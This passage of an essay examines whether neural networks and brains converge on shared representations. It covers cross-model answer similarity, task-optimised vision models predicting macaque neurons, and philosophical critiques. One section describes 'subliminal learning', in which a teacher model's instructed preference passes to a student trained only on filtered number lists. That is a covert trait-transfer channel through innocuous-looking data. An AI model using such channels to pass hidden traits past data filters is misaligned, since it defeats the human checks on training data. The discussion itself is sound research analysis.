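When a question has no single correct answer, agreement between models is more likely to come from shared texts or shared training methods than from a shared model of reality. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 such questions that people had asked chatbots. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 language models and sampled 50 answers per question from each. To compare the answers, they converted them to vectors with an embedding model and measured cosine similarity.

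For the 25 models in the main analysis, different models' answers to the same question had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Randomly paired answers to different questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some models shared phrases word for word. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Jiang and colleagues suggest that the cause could be shared data sources or training on text written by other models, but they did not test either explanation.

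The similarity scores overstate the agreement. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same question share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. When they selected pairs of such answers that expressed different ideas, the median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. In the original data, pairs of answers to the same question scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is some agreement beyond these shared features.

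Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A language model labelled the answers, so the ideas could be counted without relying on embeddings. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and the next most common image, a sculptor, in 18.4%. This was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Human writers have long compared time to a river, so the models could have learned the comparison separately from ordinary books and web pages. Neither study collected answers from people, so we don't know whether the models agree more than human writers would.

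These experiments compare outputs, and models can give the same answer with different representations. Still, the results suggest that the models' training has more in common than the objective and the world the data describes.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also influence another through data that seem to have nothing to do with what it passes on. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

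1. Instruct a language model, the teacher, to love wolves.
2. Have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else.
3. Train a second model, the student, on these numbers without the instruction about wolves.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names the wolf much more often than before. In these experiments, the teacher and student start as copies of the same model, with identical weights.

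A toy example shows why this could matter. Suppose a network outputs w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, and a teacher and a student both start with the weights (0, 0). The teacher's weights then change to (1, 0). The student trains only on the input (1, 1), for which the teacher outputs 1, and gradient descent takes its weights to (0.5, 0.5). Its output for (1, 0), an input it wasn't trained on, rises from 0 to 0.5, halfway to the teacher's output of 1. A student that starts at (0, 3) ends at (−1, 2). It matches the teacher equally well on the training input, but its output for (1, 0) falls from 0 to −1, further from the teacher's. So what a network learns from the same data can depend on its starting weights. The example is only an analogy, because the teacher in the experiment got its preference from an instruction, not from a change in its weights.

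Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They trained students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small trainable matrix to each of the model's main matrices. A setting called the rank limits how complicated this addition can be. The table shows how often a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters mentioned a wolf in its answers after training, compared with 8.9% before. The system prompt is the standard text that precedes each conversation.

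| LoRA rank | With the system prompt used in training | With no system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The effect was strongest at a medium rank and mostly vanished without the familiar prompt. It also disappeared when the researchers trained all the student's weights, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1.

Subliminal learning is therefore a poor explanation for similarity between models from different developers, because those models start from different weights and all of their weights are trained. Training on ordinary text written by other models is a more plausible explanation, because that text openly contains their wording and ideas. But the experiments show that a student can still depend on its teacher after every visible trace of a trait is removed from the data.

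## Does convergence justify explanation by the objective alone?

The fourth and last step of the argument is that researchers can explain a network's internal structure from its objective, without examining the mechanism. The best case for this step comes from neuroscience. Networks optimised only to recognise objects predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' brains, which suggests that the task shaped both the networks and the brains.

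### Predicting neurons from a task

When a monkey looks at an object, visual signals pass through a chain of brain areas called the ventral stream. Neurons in the first area, V1, respond mainly to edges. V4 is in the middle, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT) is at the end. Before 2014, researchers could model V1 fairly well but had little success with V4 and IT.

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded from 168 sites in IT while monkeys viewed 5,760 images of animals, cars, faces and other objects. They showed the same images to thousands of small convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. For each network they measured two things:

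- how accurately a linear classifier could name the object from the network's outputs;
- how well a weighted sum of those outputs could predict each site's response to new images.

Networks that were better at naming objects were also better at predicting neurons' responses. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen settings and 0.78 among networks found by searching for good performance. The best performers predicted the responses as well as networks chosen specifically to predict them.

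Yamins and colleagues then searched for a larger network that performed well on a separate set of images, with different objects and backgrounds. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable (non-noise) variance in IT, almost twice as much as the best earlier model. Its middle layers predicted responses in V4. The researchers used brain recordings only to fit the weighted sums, not to build the network.

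Yamins and colleagues tested whether separating the categories is enough to predict IT, using a hypothetical model that was given every object's category. It predicted IT better than chance but much worse than the network did. They concluded that high performance and a layered architecture work together, and that neither is sufficient on its own. In the small networks, the filter weights were random and the search adjusted 57 settings, such as the number of layers, so the task shaped these networks partly by selecting their design. The objective alone therefore does not explain even the founding result of this research programme.

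### Explanation by constraint

Cao and Yamins use these results to argue that we can understand a system without a list of its parts. For them, we understand a system if we know what its behaviour depends on. A short formula can provide this knowledge. For example, V1 neurons behave roughly like a set of edge filters described by one equation, and the equation shows what would happen if some orientations were missing. Nobody has such a formula for the weights of a deep network, and there may be none for the brain. But we can still ask why the neurons respond as they do, and answer that a system of this kind could not do its task if they responded differently.

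One of their examples is a single-layer network that Olshausen and Field described in 1996. It learned to transmit images while keeping its total activity low, and it developed filters resembling those of V1, although nobody had built them in. The goals of accuracy and low activity offer a reason for V1's edge detectors that does not require tracing any neuron's connections.

Cao and Yamins support this kind of explanation with a version of the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science. The original argument is that accurate predictions are evidence that a theory is true, because a false theory would be very unlikely to make them. Cao and Yamins argue that if the task and the architecture had nothing to do with why IT neurons respond as they do, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for a network optimised for the task to predict those responses. This argument works only if the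 responses are difficult to predict, and they point out that shallower networks, networks that had not been optimised, and layers corresponding to the wrong brain area all did worse.

The argument makes it likely that the network and the brain have something relevant in common, but it does not show how much. Half of the explainable variance remained unexplained. Cao and Yamins make a weaker claim than step 4. They call their approach a heuristic, do not claim that any task has a unique solution, and accept that development or historical accident may explain many features of the brain.

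### How the programme has fared

In 2014, Yamins and colleagues expected that if the correlation held, networks that recognised objects better would also predict IT better. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) reports that networks still account for only about half of the variance in IT, and that scores have hardly changed in ten years. James DiCarlo, a co-author of the 2014 study, noticed around 2018 that newer networks seemed to match the brain less well. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that vision networks more than about 70% accurate predicted IT worse than less accurate ones. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) found that more training data kept making networks' behaviour more like people's, but stopped improving their match with neurons.

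Cao and Yamins could reply that they expect systems with different tasks and resources to find different solutions, and that classifying photographs from the web is not quite what a monkey's visual system evolved to do. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because researchers could attribute any mismatch to a difference in task. To test it, they would have to say beforehand which task the brain performs and how close a match they expect.

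Results for language are mixed. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compare language models with brain scans. Several found that larger models predict brain activity better. However, when Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same architecture and layer width, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. A wider layer gives the regression more predictors, whatever the model has learned. The review also describes models trained on 100 million words that already matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. Further gains in predicting words did not improve the match.

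López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the platonic hypothesis, but accept that neither model size nor word prediction fully explains the match between models and the brain. The second point matters more for step 4. If lowering the loss further does not bring a model closer to the brain, something other than the loss must also affect how similar they are.

Some teams have moved away from task-driven models. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others have released or begun building large models trained on brain data. Such models might predict neurons' responses better, but their objective could not explain why neurons respond as they do, because it is only to match the recordings. In *The Journal of Neuroscience*, Bing Wen Brunton and Mineault debate whether models that predict the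 brain also help explain it.

Mineault points out that if the platonic hypothesis held exactly for brains, neuroscientists could just wait for AI models to improve. He treats convergence as the default and thinks researchers should study where brains and networks diverge.

### Predicting in the other direction

Standard tests measure whether a network can predict neurons, which does not reveal what else the network represents. Suppose a network has four units, each encoding a different, unrelated property of a picture, and a group of neurons encodes only two of those properties. The network can predict every neuron perfectly, even though the neurons can predict only two of its four units.

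Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar (2026) tested how well networks predict neurons and how well neurons predict networks, using 288 recording sites in the IT of two macaques. The animals performed 45 tasks that required telling one object from another, according to Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro* (2026). The study used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object and 300 stylised versions, such as drawings and outlines. The networks predicted the neurons' responses fairly well, but those responses could not predict many of the networks' features.

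Muzellec and Kar found that each monkey's neurons could predict the other's, which suggests that recording so few sites doesn't explain why neurons predict networks badly. Increasing a network's capacity, or optimising it for a single task, improved its predictions of neurons but made the network harder to predict from them. A network's score on the standard test, which measures only how well it predicts neurons, can therefore rise while the network becomes less like the brain.

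The features that matched the brain also better predicted how people and monkeys behaved. In SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All*, Kar suggests that networks solve visual tasks partly with strategies that the brain may not use. Mineault adds that networks trained to resist adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool them, were easier to predict from brain activity. This would make sense if many of the features that don't match the brain are brittle ones that an ordinary training objective rewards.

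Chen and Bonner (2025) seem to have found the opposite, a small set of dimensions that brains share with many different networks. Mineault attributes this to their method, which gives most weight to dimensions with high variance. Suppose a brain and a network share two dimensions with a variance of 10 each, and the network has 20 more of its own with a variance of 0.5 each. Their CKA is 0.99, although 20 of the network's 22 dimensions have no counterpart in the brain. The task may explain the shared dimensions, but we would still have to explain the others.

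### Why a structure is common, and how it works

An objective may explain why a structure keeps appearing without explaining how the structure works. Cao and Yamins regard these two kinds of explanation as complementary. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* similarly allows that people who think deep networks explain vision can accept that the explanation is incomplete.

This is a good defense of explanation by constraint, but it does not justify leaving out the mechanism. Networks that add numbers with the clock algorithm and networks that use the pizza algorithm have the same objective and training data, yet they fail differently when researchers remove some of their circles. Predicting these failures requires knowing which algorithm a network uses.

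Technology Networks' *Miniaturized AI Model Recreates the Primate Visual System* describes another example. Cowley and colleagues (2026) trained large networks to predict the responses of neurons in macaque V4, then compressed the networks to about a thousandth of their size. They found that the model neurons in the small networks all started with simple features such as edges and colours, but developed different preferences by combining them in different ways. Some V4 neurons, for example, respond strongly to dots. Someone who knows that the visual system has to recognise objects might expect it to have useful intermediate features, but wouldn't know from that how a particular neuron detects dots.

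Chirimuuta argues in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* that there is a trade-off between accurate prediction and understanding. If so, explaining networks by their objectives is attractive because it offers some understanding of networks whose mechanisms are too complicated to follow. But Cowley and colleagues' work suggests that researchers can sometimes simplify the mechanism instead.

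### One geometry, many mechanisms

Also, even a perfect match between two networks' kernels would not show that the networks work in the same way. A kernel does not specify which neurons carry the information, what computation produced it, or how later layers use it.

Cao and Yamins expect successful systems to resemble each other only in ways that matter for their function. This answers the objection if the remaining differences are irrelevant, but relevance depends on what researchers want to know. The hidden layers of the linear networks P and Q differ in a way that seems irrelevant to the function they share, but Q is more sensitive to noise in its weights, which would matter to someone who plans to store the weights with lower precision.

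Researchers have to decide how similar networks must be to count as alike before comparing them. If they decide which differences are relevant only afterwards, no result could refute the claim that good solutions are alike.

### Shared causes and common descent

The objective may not be what the systems have in common. Cao and Yamins stress that the networks that best predicted the brain came from computer vision researchers who wanted to win competitions and knew little neuroscience. But they concede that these researchers may have used designs from people inspired by neuroscience decades earlier. Huh and colleagues suggest that brains and networks may be similar because their tasks and data impose similar constraints. They also cite work that credits the generality of a representation more than any particular task.

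The 2014 experiment gives a partial answer. All the small networks belonged to one broad class of designs, and within that class, performance predicted a network's match with IT much better than any single setting did. This supports an explanation that combines task, data and architecture, but the experiment does not show what would happen in a very different class.

Biologists face a similar problem when two species share a trait, because both may have inherited it from a common ancestor. Cao and Yamins give swimming fins as an example of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same solution. Whales have a tail fin like fish, although their land-living ancestors had none. But a fish's tail fin is vertical and moves from side to side, while a whale's is horizontal and moves up and down, because whales inherited a spine that bends that way. The need to swim explains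 why both animals have a tail fin but not which way it moves, which depends on each animal's ancestry.

Cao and Yamins distinguish four histories that could lie behind a trait:

| Which solutions are possible? | What evolved? | Should a network with the same task resemble the brain? |
|---|---|---|
| One, and only one lineage could reach it | That solution, once | Yes |
| Only similar ones | Similar solutions in separate lineages | Yes |
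| Several different ones | Only one of them | No |
| Several different ones | Several of them | No |

The first and third histories leave the same evidence, a single solution in a single lineage. Researchers cannot rerun evolution to tell them apart, but they can train a network many times and change one factor at a time. If networks with very different designs all arrived at the brain's solution, the third history would become less plausible.

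The comparison with evolution fails in other ways too. A network has a fixed, explicit loss, whereas an animal has to meet many needs in a changing environment. Brains also have to grow from an embryo and run on limited energy. And AI developers copy successful designs from each other, so two language models may resemble each other more as two species of whale do, through shared ancestry, than as a whale and a fish do, through convergence.

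Biologists check whether the common ancestor already had the trait. The nearest equivalent for networks is to measure their similarity before training. The shared dimensions that Mahner and colleagues found in vision models pass this check, but the similarity between the language models in *Convergence Without Understanding* does not, because those models were more similar before training than after.

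### Is the shared structure a model of reality?

Huh and colleagues think networks converge to a statistical model of reality. *Reality and Practice*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts the evidence for convergence but objects to this interpretation. A kernel contains only relations between inputs, and the mutual-information kernel that Huh and colleagues derived reflects only how often observations occur together. The paper argues that this mathematics does not require an ideal reality behind the data.

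*Reality and Practice* offers an alternative based on Wittgenstein's later philosophy. On this view, people group things in ways that are useful to them, and the members of a category, such as games, can resemble each other in overlapping ways without all sharing one property. Pictures and words match because human practice connects them, within limits set by the physical world. The shared geometry would then describe human practice at a particular time and would change as the practice changed.

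*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations share structure, but objects that the distribution of events in the world is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge to it.

The mutual-information kernel partly addresses both objections. Representations can converge to this kernel, which describes both the data and the events if every event has exactly one picture and one word. But real photographs and captions do not meet that condition, and people choose what to photograph and what to mention. To compare the two interpretations, researchers could train language models on texts from different periods. If *Reality and Practice* is right, the geometry of word representations should change as people use words differently, even when the things those words refer to stay the same.

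*The Concept of Representation in ML* also raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a pattern of activations occurs when a network sees a dog, and also when it sees a fox in poor light. The pattern could represent "dog", in which case the network is wrong about the fox, or "dog or fox in poor light", in which case it is right. Correlations fit both descriptions, and finding the same pattern in a second network does not show which is correct. The paper suggests that a stronger hypothesis may require analysing representations through tasks. Researchers would then have to look at what the network does with the pattern, so they could not ignore the mechanism.

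### Explanation by the environment

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis attributes convergence more to the environment than to the objective. The LessWrong post *an ontology of representations limits of universality* groups it with the platonic hypothesis under the shared idea that the world has a natural structure, which any sufficiently capable intelligence that has to make predictions will eventually discover. For example, almost anyone who wants to predict whether a hot-air balloon will rise needs the temperature of the air, not the position of every molecule.

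On this account, the objective has to reward good predictions, but its exact form should matter little. If the account is right, researchers might be able to interpret a network using concepts that people already have. This would be possible because of the structure of the world, though, so they could not expect it of a network trained on an arbitrary objective.

Experiments suggest that the environment is not sufficient, since Mahner and colleagues found that the task had a large effect even among networks trained on the same images. A defender of natural abstractions could reply that removing noise from an image, one of the less successful tasks, requires less knowledge of the world than recognising objects. Morcos and colleagues found low agreement among networks trained on random labels, which gives this reply some support because that task gave the networks no regularity to learn.

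### What could we have predicted before looking?

It is easy to find a reason for a structure after discovering it. A better test of explanation by objective is whether researchers could have predicted the structure in advance:

1. Derive a measurable property from the objective and the data, and state which result would count as a failure.
2. Train new networks that differ in architecture, optimiser and seed, and check whether they have the property.
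3. Check untrained networks and networks with other objectives. The prediction supports the explanation only if these networks lack the property or have it to a lesser degree.

In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that the link they expected between object recognition and the inferior temporal cortex (IT) held for a larger network. However, they had extrapolated from smaller networks that they had already compared with the brain, and they stayed within one class of architectures. Nobody had derived the result from the objective and the data alone.

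The same expectation failed for later networks, which recognised objects more accurately but matched IT less closely. Higher accuracy did go with a closer match, but only over a limited range, and no one could have predicted from the objective where that range would end.

Predictions about networks themselves also work in some cases and not in others. For an idealised contrastive learner, we can calculate the mutual-information kernel before training. But we cannot predict from the addition table which frequencies a network will use to add modulo 59, because they can change with the random seed.

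One recent model did reveal something new, but its designers had given it brain-like wiring as well as a task. Hodžić, in *Computational model discovers new types of neurons hidden in decade-old dataset*, describes the model, which was wired like a brain circuit involved in learning and decisions. Without training on neural data, it learned to sort patterns of dots, a task that macaques had performed in 2014. Some of its neurons predicted the wrong answer and became more active as learning progressed. The researchers then found the same signal in the old recordings, where they had overlooked it. Training an ordinary network on the same task and looking for such neurons would show whether the task alone could have led to the discovery.
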